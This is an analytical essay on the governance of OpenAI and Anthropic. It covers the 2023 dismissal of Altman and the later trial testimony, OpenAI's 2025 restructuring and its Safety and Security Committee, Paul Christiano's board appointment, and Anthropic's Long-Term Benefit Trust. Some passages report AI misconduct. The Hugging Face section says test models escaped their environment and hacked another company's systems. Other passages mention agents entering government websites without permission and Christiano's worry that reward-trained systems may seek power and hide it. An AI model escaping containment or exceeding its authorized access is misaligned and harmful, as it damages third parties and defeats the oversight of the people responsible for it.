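Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and Murati all testified that Altman had been dishonest or misleading. Murati said he would tell one person one thing and another the opposite, and that he was "creating chaos", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). When Musk's lawyer asked about the four witnesses, Altman said he wasn't aware of what they had said but did not agree, The Mendocino Voice reports. According to Lopatto, Altman said he felt bad about the "misunderstandings" with the board, and that he came back because he cared about the mission and the people, although he could have made a lot of money at Microsoft.

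None of these witnesses was neutral. Toner and McCauley were defending a decision that had failed, and Altman was defending his reputation and his job. Sutskever still had a financial stake in OpenAI and guessed that it was paying his lawyers. His criticism of Altman is more believable because it could hurt the company and so reduce the value of his stake. His criticism of the board helps OpenAI, but it also reflects badly on him, because he was one of the four members who voted to dismiss Altman. The jury did not have to decide whom to believe, since it found that Musk had sued too late.

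The accounts of whether the dismissal was about safety conflict less than they first seem to. The lawyers, Shear and Taylor all said that it was not a dispute over a dangerous product, and Toner blamed a pattern of behavior instead of any single act. But some of that behavior concerned safety reviews. Musk's side paid David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, $1,500 an hour to testify. He said that a nonprofit board with OpenAI's mission could not accept a chief executive skipping such a review and falsely saying that none was required, even if the model later proved safe. He was assuming that Musk's lawyers could prove those facts. His general point is still sound, because a board that learns about safety mostly from the chief executive cannot oversee safety if he misleads the board.

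### Whether the board could have won

One explanation for the failure is that the directors handled the dismissal badly. They gave a reason that nobody outside the board could assess and said little more as the staff turned against them. They appointed an interim chief executive who wanted Altman back, and then another who threatened to leave unless they showed him evidence for their decision. Nadella called the board's conduct "amateur city". Sutskever testified that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. He also testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way, which was a serious misjudgment given that he had worked with them since the company began.

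The directors had some excuse for the secrecy. They had exactly the four votes they needed, Altman wanted Toner off the board, and consulting Microsoft or senior staff might have alerted him. But these reasons don't explain why the directors said so little after the vote. They may have wanted to protect Murati, who had supplied most of the screenshots and was then running the company, or their lawyers may have advised caution. Either would be understandable, though a short list of incidents might have done much to reassure undecided employees.

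Another explanation is that the staff, Microsoft and other investors held the real authority, so the directors would have failed however well they had managed the dismissal. According to *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026), Nadella denied demanding Altman's return but acknowledged offering to pay up to $29 billion to bring him and others to Microsoft. For 770 employees, that would come to about $38 million each, and the board had nothing comparable to offer them for staying.

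A small model shows how the staff could turn so quickly. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that an employee values a job at an intact OpenAI under a new chief at 10, a job at an OpenAI that most colleagues have left at 2, and the best job elsewhere at 3. If *p* is the chance that most colleagues stay, staying is worth

10 × *p* + 2 × (1 − *p*)

This is more than 3 whenever *p* is above one in eight. Then Microsoft offers everyone a job worth 6, and staying is better only if *p* is above one in two. An employee who agrees with the directors may still side with Altman because everyone else seems to be leaving.

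Rosie Campbell, who worked on preparing for AGI at OpenAI, signed the letter for roughly this reason. According to a trial report carried by Sarkari Forms, she testified that she feared employees would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. Murati backed Altman's return because she thought the company was at catastrophic risk of falling apart. The directors could have raised *p* by handling the dismissal better, but they had no control over Microsoft's offer.

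Altman wrote after his return that OpenAI had not lost a single employee, so nobody knows how many of the 747 employees who signed the letter threatening to resign would have left. Signing was easier than resigning, Microsoft would have had to absorb them, and some might have stayed if the directors had held out for a month. But the directors would have been running a company whose leading researchers were leaving for Microsoft, which also supplied its computing power.

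The directors could in principle have let OpenAI collapse. When executives told them that this would be inconsistent with the mission, Toner answered, as Sutskever recalled, that it would be consistent with it. The Charter makes her answer easier to defend, since OpenAI's duty was to humanity and not to its own survival. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he was sure these were not among them. The practical difficulty was that Microsoft had offered to hire the staff. If they had moved there together, they would have continued much the same work inside an ordinary company with no nonprofit above it. Letting OpenAI collapse would have slowed them for a while but would also have ended the board's influence over them.

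### Evidence that could settle it

The two explanations lead to different expectations about facts that are still mostly private:

| Evidence | If bad handling was decisive | If staff and capital held real authority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Employees' messages from the first weekend | Many were undecided and asked for reasons | Most wanted Altman back whatever he had done |
| What well-informed insiders did | Those who knew the complaints stayed with the board | They backed Altman's return anyway |
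| Microsoft's private plans | It would have accepted a well-prepared successor | It would have hired Altman and his team regardless |
| Investors' messages about the share sale | They would have bought under a new chief | They would have bought only if Altman returned |

Only the second row has much public evidence, and it favors the second explanation. Murati and Sutskever knew the complaints better than anyone, but both ended up supporting Altman's return. Sutskever testified that nothing he had learned since had changed his view of the safety review episode. A fuller public statement would have made no difference to at least these two, because they changed sides out of fear for the company.

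Altman's later career is weak evidence for the same conclusion. Toner gave her reasons for dismissing him on a podcast in 2024, and four former colleagues criticized him under oath, but he was still chief executive in late 2026. By then, however, OpenAI had a different board and was much larger, and many of the people who had complained had left.

Some evidence also supports the first explanation. Shear and Nadella both insisted on Monday that the partnership between their companies was solid, which suggests that Microsoft might have worked with a new chief executive if the staff had stayed. If Murati had been willing to lead the company permanently and tell colleagues why she had lost confidence in Altman, many more of them might have waited. Pachocki and others who left on the first day might have gone anyway.

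The directors probably made a difficult dismissal hopeless by handling it badly. But to handle it well, they would have needed a successor the staff would follow, the support of several senior researchers, and Microsoft's agreement not to hire everyone. Microsoft and the researchers could each have refused, so the board had much less real authority to replace the chief executive than OpenAI's legal documents gave it.

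### The cost of a failed attempt

The directors also lost the everyday influence they had before the vote. Toner and McCauley could no longer ask questions at board meetings, and Sutskever, who had led much of OpenAI's research, left the company in May 2024. A backer who values a control right should therefore consider what it could lose if it uses the right and fails, including the right itself. The directors may have lost less than it seems, since Altman was already trying to remove Toner and their majority might not have lasted much longer.

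The new board made some useful changes. It set up an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors, so it could hear from them without going through the chief executive, and it tightened its conflict-of-interest rules. Campbell worried that the new directors lacked the old ones' experience with safety. At the end of 2024 she learned that OpenAI was dissolving her team, and she left because she saw no other job there where she could do the same work.

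In May 2024 Toner and McCauley argued in The Economist that no AI company could be trusted to regulate itself, according to Fortune (2024). When McCauley joined the board, she had hoped that OpenAI's structure would withstand pressure from investors. Microsoft could offer jobs to the people the directors were supposed to oversee, so it did not need to vote out any directors.

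## OpenAI's restructuring and the foundation's powers since 2024

In December 2024, thirteen months after Altman's return, OpenAI's new board proposed to give up the nonprofit's control of the business, which the old directors had tried to use. A public benefit corporation would have run the business, and the nonprofit would have become a minority shareholder and lost its power to dismiss the chief executive. The nonprofit would have had its own staff for charitable work in health care, education and science.

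OpenAI wanted a structure that would help it raise capital and attract staff. *Our structure*, its account of the version it finally adopted, gives the same reason. Investors had a further reason to like the plan after the old board fired Sam Altman in November 2023.

Lawyers and AI safety advocates organized Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the plan. In *An Open Letter*, they argued that OpenAI's legal purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, not to build AGI. They considered control over AGI so central to that purpose that directors who gave it up would breach their duty to the public. If they were right, the nonprofit could not sell its control even at a fair price, because money for health care or education would not replace that control.

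On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI changed course after prompting from Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, the attorneys general of Delaware and California. In a letter to Bonta ten days after the announcement, OpenAI (2025) conceded nothing about the law and wrote that many of its opponents' legal arguments "collapse under a fair account of the facts". Not For Private Gain, one of the critics, still objected that directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation have no primary duty to its mission, so the nonprofit might appoint people who then had to weigh safety against investors' returns.

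OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of OpenAI Group PBC, a stake then worth $130 billion. Microsoft, employees and other investors hold the rest, as CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports. The foundation also received a warrant entitling it to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The restructuring removed the caps on investors' profits.

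### Why the attorneys general could get terms that donors could not

Unlike the attorneys general of Delaware and California, Musk had to show that he had standing to sue and that he had attached conditions to his gifts. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated there, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charities that hold assets or do business in the state. Both could rely on the purpose stated in OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, so they didn't need to rely on promises made to donors by email.

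Unlike Musk, they also acted in time. Jennings began her review on 9 October 2024, when news of the plan came out and before OpenAI formally announced it.

Attorneys general Jennings and Bonta also avoided the hold-up problem. They had given OpenAI nothing that it could use up, and in 2025 OpenAI needed them to state that they would not object to its restructuring. They could withhold that statement until they got better terms. They could also pay for expert help. Jennings hired independent lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to check whether the nonprofit was getting a fair deal.

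The attorneys general have less to bargain with now that they have given that statement. They still have signed agreements and the power to sue, which is more than Musk had, but lawsuits are slow and uncertain. They are also elected officials with many other duties, and their successors may care less about AI. Even in 2025, California had interests besides safety. Its agreement opens with several paragraphs about jobs and tax revenue, and OpenAI promised to keep its headquarters in the state as long as that is compatible with its mission.

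### The California memorandum

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out what OpenAI agreed to. The foundation holds a special class of shares, Class N. While it holds those shares, it alone appoints the company's directors, and it can also remove directors. The company needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or its main assets, or, with some exceptions, create other shares that vote on directors.

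Besides the foundation, two-thirds of the shareholders can remove directors, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). If every share carries one vote and the foundation votes its 26% against a removal, about 90% of the other votes would have to favor it. The foundation would then choose the replacement. Investors could remove a few directors they disliked this way, but they would struggle to take over the board.

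On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore the stockholders' financial interests. PBC directors usually have to balance the two, but an OpenAI director can't justify an unsafe release by pointing to the share price. A director could argue, however, that the release serves the mission, for example because a less careful competitor would otherwise get ahead, and a judge would have trouble rejecting that argument.

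The Safety and Security Committee must remain a committee of the foundation. The company has to sign a contract giving it "an effective approval right" over actions related to safety and security. The committee can require safety changes or halt a model's release even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. The committee's chair cannot be a director of the company but attends its board meetings and receives whatever its directors receive.

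The foundation can also ask the company for staff, research and access to its models, all for free. If the two disagree about what the foundation reasonably needs, the foundation's board decides. This addresses a major weakness of the board that dismissed Altman, which had no staff of its own. OpenAI must also publish a yearly report on progress towards its mission, and its leaders must meet regularly with the attorney general's office.

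The foundation's board may give up its Class N shares if it chooses. It must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or a change in the company's mission, but this doesn't give the attorney general a veto. An attorney general who objected would have to go to court within about three weeks or try to undo the deal later. OpenAI agreed that a San Francisco court would hear any dispute, which avoids an argument over California's authority. Only the attorney general and OpenAI are parties to the memorandum, so the early donors can't enforce it.

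The memorandum does not define "safety and security". It refers to a September 2024 resolution for the committee's full powers, but neither that resolution nor the contract with the company is public. Zico Kolter, the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist who chairs the committee, reads its job broadly. He said in an interview carried by Fortune (2025) that it covers "the entire swath of safety and security issues", and the examples given with the interview range from weapons of mass destruction to chatbots that harm people's mental health. A broad reading would help the committee, but the company may not share it when a decision is expensive.

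### Weaker than the old structure, stronger than the first plan

| | From 2019 | December 2024 plan | Since October 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The nonprofit's control | Managed the company | A minority shareholder's votes | Appoints directors and approves safety decisions |
| Mission before profit | Always | No | On safety and security only |
| AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit to govern | No special right | No special right |
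| Financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Roughly 9% to 19%, by press reports | 26%, plus the warrant |

The third row of this comparison, from Not For Private Gain, shows the biggest loss for someone who supported OpenAI because of its original design. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology used to exclude AGI, so the nonprofit could have decided not to sell AGI. The foundation can now influence that decision only through its powers over safety and over who sits on the company's board.

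Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law scholar at the University of California, Los Angeles, thinks the settlement protects the mission better than the earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly to hand out grants. She is less confident about how it works in practice. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and she told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She also said that the law requires OpenAI to publish so little that outsiders can hardly judge how well it is governed.

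Not For Private Gain's lawyers broadly agree. They call the foundation's powers a significant downgrade from the old structure, but point out that attorneys general may watch OpenAI more closely now. Before 2025, the attorneys general had a general power over the nonprofit that they might never use, but now they have specific promises to check and meetings where they can ask about them. The old structure gave the directors more authority than they could use in 2023, so a narrower power that a state will help enforce could be worth more, provided someone uses it.

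### How OpenAI approves a model

OpenAI follows its Preparedness Framework, a policy for handling severe risks, when it decides whether to release a model. The steps are roughly these:

1. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI staff, judges whether the model has crossed a threshold for dangerous capabilities and whether the safeguards are good enough. It then makes a recommendation.
2. Altman, or someone he designates, decides whether the model is safe enough to release.
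3. The Safety and Security Committee can accept that decision, ask for more information, require further safeguards or halt the release.

When Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee in 2024, its members included Sam Altman, and OpenAI said it was responsible for "making recommendations". By November 2025 the committee had four members, without Altman, and could stop a release.

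The memorandum mentions both a right to approve releases and a power to halt them. The unpublished contract presumably settles whether OpenAI can release a model if the committee says nothing. Kolter has described a "final review" of models, which suggests that the committee normally sees them before release.

OpenAI's own policy does not yet reflect these arrangements. In a review of the first ten months, Not For Private Gain (2026) notes that the company last updated its framework in April 2025, before the restructuring, and that the framework does not mention the committee's power to require safeguards. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second, narrower framework to comply with Californian and European rules. California can fine the company for violating this second framework.

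### Known uses of the committee's power

Kolter gave the only detailed public account of how the committee has used its power when he testified in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. He said it had twice "formally requested a delay of models" and had many other times asked for more data before its final review, which also caused delays. He said nobody pushed back when the committee used its authority.

Kolter's testimony is better evidence than anyone has produced for Karnofsky's seat or DeepMind's ethics board, because he was under oath and described specific occasions when the committee asked for something and got it. But he did not say which models it delayed, for how long or why. A manager can easily accept a week's delay, and the lack of resistance may mean that the committee has never asked for something the company badly wanted to refuse.

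OpenAI also slowed its own work twice in the second half of 2026. In August it said it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it was preparing. It slowed development until it had better safeguards, as its framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In late September it paused training of its most advanced models, and a week later it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at completing tasks but needed better protection against unauthorized behavior. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

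Both accounts describe company decisions and mention no order from the committee. Managers may have been careful partly because they expected the committee to object, in which case it deserves some credit for those decisions. But they had other good reasons for caution. OpenAI had just disclosed that its agents had entered government websites without permission, its own researchers had raised concerns, and AI executives were about to meet the president. The committee's power matters most when managers want to go ahead, and the public record contains no clear case of that kind.

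### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. One warning came on 27 June, when the company's responders linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that they did not need to stop it. Another came on 4 July, when the agents crashed an internal server. Engineers patched it, and three days later the company resumed its hacking tests. Around 700 agents went on to take part in the attack, and OpenAI did not realize for a week that its models were responsible.

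A veto over releases could not have prevented this because the models were still in testing. A commenter on Christiano's appointment made the same point about the worst risks from AI, which he expected to come mostly from training and from the company's own use of its models. The committee's remit does include "model development", so it could have asked OpenAI to stop the tests or monitor them better, but only if it had known about the warning signs. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone told the committee about them, though OpenAI has said the committee will oversee its investigation.

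The committee's members are part-time directors, and the foundation has no publicly known staff to help them watch the company. In March, *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (Taylor, 2026) announced the foundation's first senior hires, all for grant programs and operations, and plans to spend at least $1 billion over a year. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in May that the foundation is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff, so one shouldn't read too much into his answer. But the foundation has a contractual right to ask for people who could investigate on the committee's behalf, and there is no sign that it has used that right.

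### Two boards with almost the same members

Before Christiano's appointment, the foundation had ten directors, and all but Kolter were also directors of the company. This overlap lets the directors see the company's business firsthand and reduces the risk that two constantly disagreeing boards could paralyze it. But the foundation is supposed to appoint the company's directors and remove them if they neglect the mission, so nine of the foundation's ten directors would be judging their own conduct.

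With Christiano, the foundation's board has eleven members. If all of them vote, removing a company director takes six votes, so at least four people who sit on both boards would have to agree. A majority would be easier to reach on the Safety and Security Committee. If the rest of the committee hasn't changed, it now has five members, and Kolter and Christiano would need only one more vote. However, the full board could later try to narrow the committee's authority. Under the memorandum, the committee keeps its power to halt releases, but its authority can be changed with advance notice to the attorney general.

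Not For Private Gain found that six of the ten earlier directors had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor and D'Angelo run companies that build on OpenAI's models. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run financial companies that are OpenAI customers. These ties make it awkward to vote against OpenAI's managers, though they don't always favor haste, since a customer may prefer a reliable supplier to a reckless one. The company's board decides for itself which directors count as independent. OpenAI did not reply when CalMatters asked what would protect the foundation's independence.

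The foundation also has money at stake. Its 26% holding is worth $130 billion, which values OpenAI at $500 billion, so the warrant would pay out at a value of around $5 trillion if OpenAI issued no new shares. The lawyers worry that this rewards speed and could bias the committee. But the old nonprofit also stood to gain if OpenAI became enormously rich, because it would have received all profits above the caps. The main change is that the foundation now gains more from ordinary growth.

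### Paul Christiano joins the foundation's board

Christiano's appointment in September 2026 is a new example of the strategy. It seems to meet the attorneys general's requirement that a second director, in addition to Kolter, serve only on the foundation's board. Christiano was once a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. He brings expertise and a reputation for taking catastrophic risks seriously. He gets a vote on the foundation's board and a seat on the committee, and he can attend the company's board meetings but not vote at them.

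In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, Christiano (2026) says he thinks AI systems may soon do AI research without human help and improve themselves very quickly. Developers currently train AI systems to get as much reward as they can, which might lead the systems to seek power and hide what they are doing. He put the overall risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He joined the board because "if OpenAI rises to the occasion we could significantly reduce risk".

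Christiano also wrote that his joining neither endorsed nor criticized OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge all AI developers by behavior it can verify. Hoffman would have replied that people draw their own conclusions from such an appointment, whatever the appointee says. Still, Open Philanthropy did not make a comparable disclaimer central to its case in 2017, and Christiano's warning makes it harder for OpenAI to present him as proof that its safety practices are sound.

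One critic, who had also been affiliated with OpenAI, resigned over the appointment from Constellation, a shared workspace for AI safety researchers. He thought AI companies had captured much of the safety community, and he took Christiano's decision as a commitment not to speak honestly about those companies. He also thought ties to OpenAI had already led safety researchers, including himself and Christiano, to behave with low integrity.

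Others pressed Christiano about the agreement he had signed on leaving OpenAI in 2021, which restricted criticism of the company. He confirmed that he had signed the standard agreement and had never discussed it publicly. He said he owned no OpenAI shares and had owned none when he joined the government. A commenter who had called his silence evidence that he would be unwilling to blow the whistle found his longer explanation fairly reasonable. His willingness to speak out matters because a director who cannot win a vote may have little left except the threat to resign and say why.

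Christiano's defenders thought that some people should give up their public voice to argue from inside powerful institutions, while others stay independent. One considered technical work at OpenAI unethical because the company would use it to build more powerful models, but thought a seat on the committee was defensible. He trusted Christiano to leave and explain why if the seat proved useless. The distinction seems sensible, because Christiano is neither funding OpenAI nor helping it train models, so his presence probably speeds up AI much less than the $30 million grant in 2017 could have.

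The OpenAI Foundation says that Christiano will now stay out of all model evaluations, and all work on OpenAI, at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The government therefore loses his help in testing the most powerful models, including those of OpenAI's competitors. Whether his committee seat is worth that loss depends on how much the committee will let him see and how often two or three of its other members agree with him.

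### Plans for a share listing

In June 2026, OpenAI filed confidentially for an initial public offering (ABC News, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026). In September, Altman said the company would not rush, according to Estrada's *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (2026). By 1 December, OpenAI had moved the expected date to the first half of 2027. It was meanwhile trying to raise up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, less than it had sought in September, because investor interest had fallen short, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

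A stock market listing would not by itself end the foundation's right to appoint directors, which lasts as long as the foundation holds its Class N shares. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that this right and the committee's contract would survive a listing. New shares would dilute the foundation's ordinary stake, which may already have fallen to about 22% after a large funding round in March 2026. At that level, other shareholders could remove a director with about 86% of their votes, down from 90%. Selling shares to pay for grants would further weaken the foundation's position.

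Listed companies also have to disclose much more, so outsiders might finally see the terms of the committee's approval right. A listing would also let more shareholders sue over the company's public benefit. Shareholders of an unlisted PBC need 2% of its shares to bring such a suit, which is $25 billion worth at a value of $1.25 trillion. After a listing, $2 million worth would be enough, which a small charity or a group of worried individuals could afford. Investors who wanted faster releases could also sue over a costly delay, but the duty to consider only the mission should give the directors a good defense if the delay was about safety.

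## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust before the share listing

Seven former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Chris Olah, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Tom Brown. According to InterCapital, they left because of differences over OpenAI's direction on AI safety. Anthropic began as a company controlled by its founders, but it promised that outsiders would eventually elect most of its directors. OpenAI, by contrast, began as a charity and later tried to reduce the charity's control over its business.

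The Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust) has up to five trustees, all outsiders with no financial stake in Anthropic. Musk and Open Philanthropy had wanted a say for themselves or someone they knew, but no donor or investor holds the Trust's power. Anyone who helped Anthropic because of the Trust was therefore relying on people whom Anthropic or the other trustees would choose.

### The gap in a public benefit corporation

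Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh the public's interests against the stockholders'. But normally only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, and companies often pay directors in shares. Anthropic argued in 2023 that this arrangement leaves directors free to protect the public but gives them little reason to do so when it costs investors money.

Anthropic based its case on externalities, which are the costs or benefits of a deal for people who had no part in it. Customers and employees can bargain with an AI company over price and terms, but the victim of an attack that a model helped to plan cannot. Anthropic expected AI to have enormous externalities and thought the law had not yet adapted to them, so it wanted most of its directors to answer to somebody besides investors.

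Anthropic expected the Trust to get involved only in rare, extreme decisions, such as whether to test a model for catastrophic risks, or protect it from theft by foreign governments, before trying to be first to market. The company also argued that profit and safety usually go together, because safety research needs the most advanced models and developing those models takes revenue. If that is right, the Trust will seldom matter, and outsiders will have few chances to see whether it works.

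Anthropic made the promise before it created the Trust. In 2021 it wrote an earlier version, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into the investment documents for the funding round led by Jaan Tallinn. The committee would not elect a director until 2023. A researcher who trusted the Amodeis but worried about what a very rich company might become could take a job because of this promise. An investor with Tallinn's doubts could see it as a reason to think Anthropic would differ from its competitors. The company could also cite it when the public asked why they should trust a business racing to build powerful AI. Nobody seems to have measured how many people joined or invested because of the promise.

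Anthropic deliberately delayed the handover to the Trust because it thought a young company works best with few people in charge and needs more checks as its effects on society grow. It also wanted time to correct mistakes in the design. This arrangement is close to what a worried backer should want, since the Trust would gain seats as Anthropic raised more money.

### How the Trust works

The Trust holds a special Class T share, which gives it the power to elect and remove some of the directors. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its filing for the share listing, the share has no economic rights and no vote on general stockholder matters. The trustees therefore can't profit from a risky release, at least not through the Trust.

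At first the share carried the right to elect one of five directors. The number would rise to two and then three as time passed or as Anthropic raised more money. Under Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, the rise to three would come on 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion, whichever was earlier. Anthropic raised the money quickly, so the Trust could elect two directors from July 2024 and three from November 2024. Anthropic later enlarged the board to seven seats and gave the Trust four of them.

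Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that choosing five people for such a role is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The trustees have since chosen new trustees themselves, though according to Morley and colleagues they must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive. Trustees serve one-year terms so that their fellow trustees can reconsider them often. Short terms make it easy to drop a trustee for neglecting the job or for annoying the others.

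On paper, the trustees have better access to information than OpenAI's directors had in 2023. They can ask Anthropic for any information or resources reasonably suited to the Trust's purpose. The company can refuse a request in order to protect customers' confidential information or avoid a clearly unreasonable expense. It must also tell the trustees in advance about certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

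The certificate that Anthropic used in 2024 gave the trustees five calendar days' notice before a transfer of shares carrying half the votes or more, but no veto over it. California's attorney general gets 21 days' notice at OpenAI. To stop a transfer in five days, the trustees would have had to persuade the directors or replace some of them. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, describes the Trust as able to stop company decisions. As far as the public documents show, it can do so only through the directors it elects.

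Those directors may not get to decide on a release either. Frazier said he had found no explicit rule in Anthropic's prospectus requiring the company to bring the release of a powerful but possibly dangerous model to the board. Unlike OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, the trustees have no known power to halt a release. They choose directors who choose the chief executive, and they might learn of a bad decision only after he has made it.

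The Trust is a purpose trust, so it has no beneficiaries who could sue the trustees for neglect. According to Morley and colleagues, Anthropic can enforce the trust agreement, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. An early critic worried that this let investors control the trustees, but someone he consulted told him the arrangement was normal in Delaware and mattered only if trustees broke the rules. It seems a more serious danger that the trustees could become too timid, because only the company and its investors could sue them, and they would have the least reason to. With a charity, an attorney general could step in, as two did at OpenAI.

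### Changing the Trust without its consent

Anthropic and its lawyers described three ways to change the Trust. The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change, or the trustees and the directors could, until the Trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could also change the Trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. In 2023 Anthropic called this last route a "failsafe" and said the required majority would grow over time, but gave no figures.

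The researcher Zach Stein-Perlman later obtained the certificate of incorporation and its earlier versions from the State of Delaware. His post *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes the thresholds for changing what the certificate provides about the Trust. Stockholders could meet them either by voting in separate classes or by voting all together:

| Votes needed | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
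| --- | --- | --- |
| By class: founders' voting shares | A majority | 75% |
| By class: preferred shares from the first round | A majority | 50% |
| By class: other voting preferred shares | A majority | 75% |
| Or all voting shares together, without the Trust's | 75% | 85% |

The frequently cited figure of 85% is therefore only one of two alternatives, and it applied only from November 2025. In addition to a stockholder vote, amending the certificate required the agreement of at least 75% of the directors, which meant four on a board of five. Once the Trust had filled its three seats, at least two of the directors it had chosen would have had to vote for any amendment that weakened the Trust.

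In October 2026 the pseudonymous writer loops reported in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026) that the certificate contained no provision for stockholders to override the Trust. The 85% figure refers to an older certificate, while loops was reading the version Anthropic had adopted that September. The newer version allows the Class T share to be converted into ordinary stock only if the Trust consents and a supermajority of several share classes agrees. Even the older certificate may not have contained a true override. Stein-Perlman noticed a clause in it that seemed to protect the Trust's powers for as long as the Class T share existed, but he could not reconcile that clause with the amendment rules.

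The override must therefore have been in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published when loops wrote. Stockholders would not need to alter the share if they could rewrite or dissolve the trust that holds it. Morley and colleagues wrote that the certificate, the trust agreement and the other main contracts all used the same amendment procedures. So before the listing, the threshold in the trust agreement was probably also 85% of the votes or the class majorities in the right-hand column. Nobody outside the company and the Trust could check the threshold or whether the directors also had to approve.

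Investors could not use the class-majority route without most of the founders' votes, and they could not use the 85% route if the founders held more than 15% of the votes. The founders probably did, in which case outside investors could not have removed the Trust on their own. The class-majority route also needed half of the preferred shares from the first round, which gave Tallinn and the other early investors a small say in the Trust's survival, although a combined vote of 85% would have bypassed them.

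The listing replaced these rules with new share classes for the founders and employees.

### Whether the Trust is powerless

In 2024, before he had seen the certificate, Stein-Perlman argued that the Trust might be powerless. Anthropic often cited it as a reason to expect the company to put safety before profit, but had not shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. He thought the override could matter even if nobody used it, because trustees who feared losing their powers might avoid a confrontation. He also suspected that the details Anthropic kept secret were embarrassing, since it would lose almost nothing by publishing the percentages or letting an independent reader describe the trust agreement.

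He thought someone might need to intervene if the trustees abused their position, so he did not argue that the Trust should have as much power as possible. He objected mainly that outsiders couldn't tell how easy it was to intervene. The certificate reassured him a little, and he later came to think its thresholds were reasonable. He had also worried that Amazon and Google, which had invested heavily in Anthropic, might control a large share of the votes, but it later became public that neither holds voting shares.

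Anthropic defended the arrangement by calling the Trust an experiment. A company rarely gets a new kind of governance right the first time, so Anthropic wanted to be able to fix a bad design even if the trustees refused. But a Trust that is easy to undo would be useless in a crisis. Anthropic compromised by having the thresholds rise over time, because it would learn more about the design's faults and also face more dangerous decisions. Morley and colleagues added that the override protects stockholders from the trustees.

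In a paper on AI companies, Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School say they think the Trust is workable because of the override, Gioino (2026) reports in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*. They compare the Trust with OpenAI's old nonprofit board, which investors could not remove and which lost its influence over safety after it dismissed Altman. Fried thinks Anthropic's trustees will push the company in a certain direction, but not too far, because they don't want investors to throw them out. If investors strongly object to a plan, he said, "I expect the guardians will back off". He acknowledged that nobody has tested this.

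Fried and Stein-Perlman make almost the same prediction, that trustees will avoid doing what most investors would hate. Fried considers this an advantage because it prevents a disaster like the one at OpenAI. It is a serious flaw for someone who wanted the Trust to be able to stop a dangerous and very profitable release. The OpenAI case partly supports Fried, since the board lost even though nobody could outvote it. But trustees who know their limits in advance may lose just as surely because they never raise an objection.

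The flaw's severity depends on the founders. If they sided with the trustees against impatient investors, the investors probably could not reach the thresholds, and the Trust would help the founders hold out. If the founders and nearly all investors wanted to go ahead, they could eventually override the Trust. A safety-minded backer would want an independent body mainly for the second case, because the founders can usually resist investors on their own while they hold enough votes.

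The certificate as of March 2025 contained a limit that drew less attention. For matters listed in a private agreement with investors, the board could need either the vote of the director elected by the preferred stockholders or the votes of at least 61% of all directors. Three of five directors is only 60%, so the Trust's three directors could win an ordinary vote but might have been one vote short on the listed matters. Outsiders didn't know what was on the list, which may have included hiring or dismissing the chief executive. The September 2026 certificate no longer contains this rule, though loops thinks the private agreement probably still gives the investors' director some powers.

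The Trust also appears to be a party to an unpublished voting agreement. Such agreements often commit stockholders to vote for particular candidates. This one may not, but if it restricts whom the trustees can elect, it could matter more than the override.

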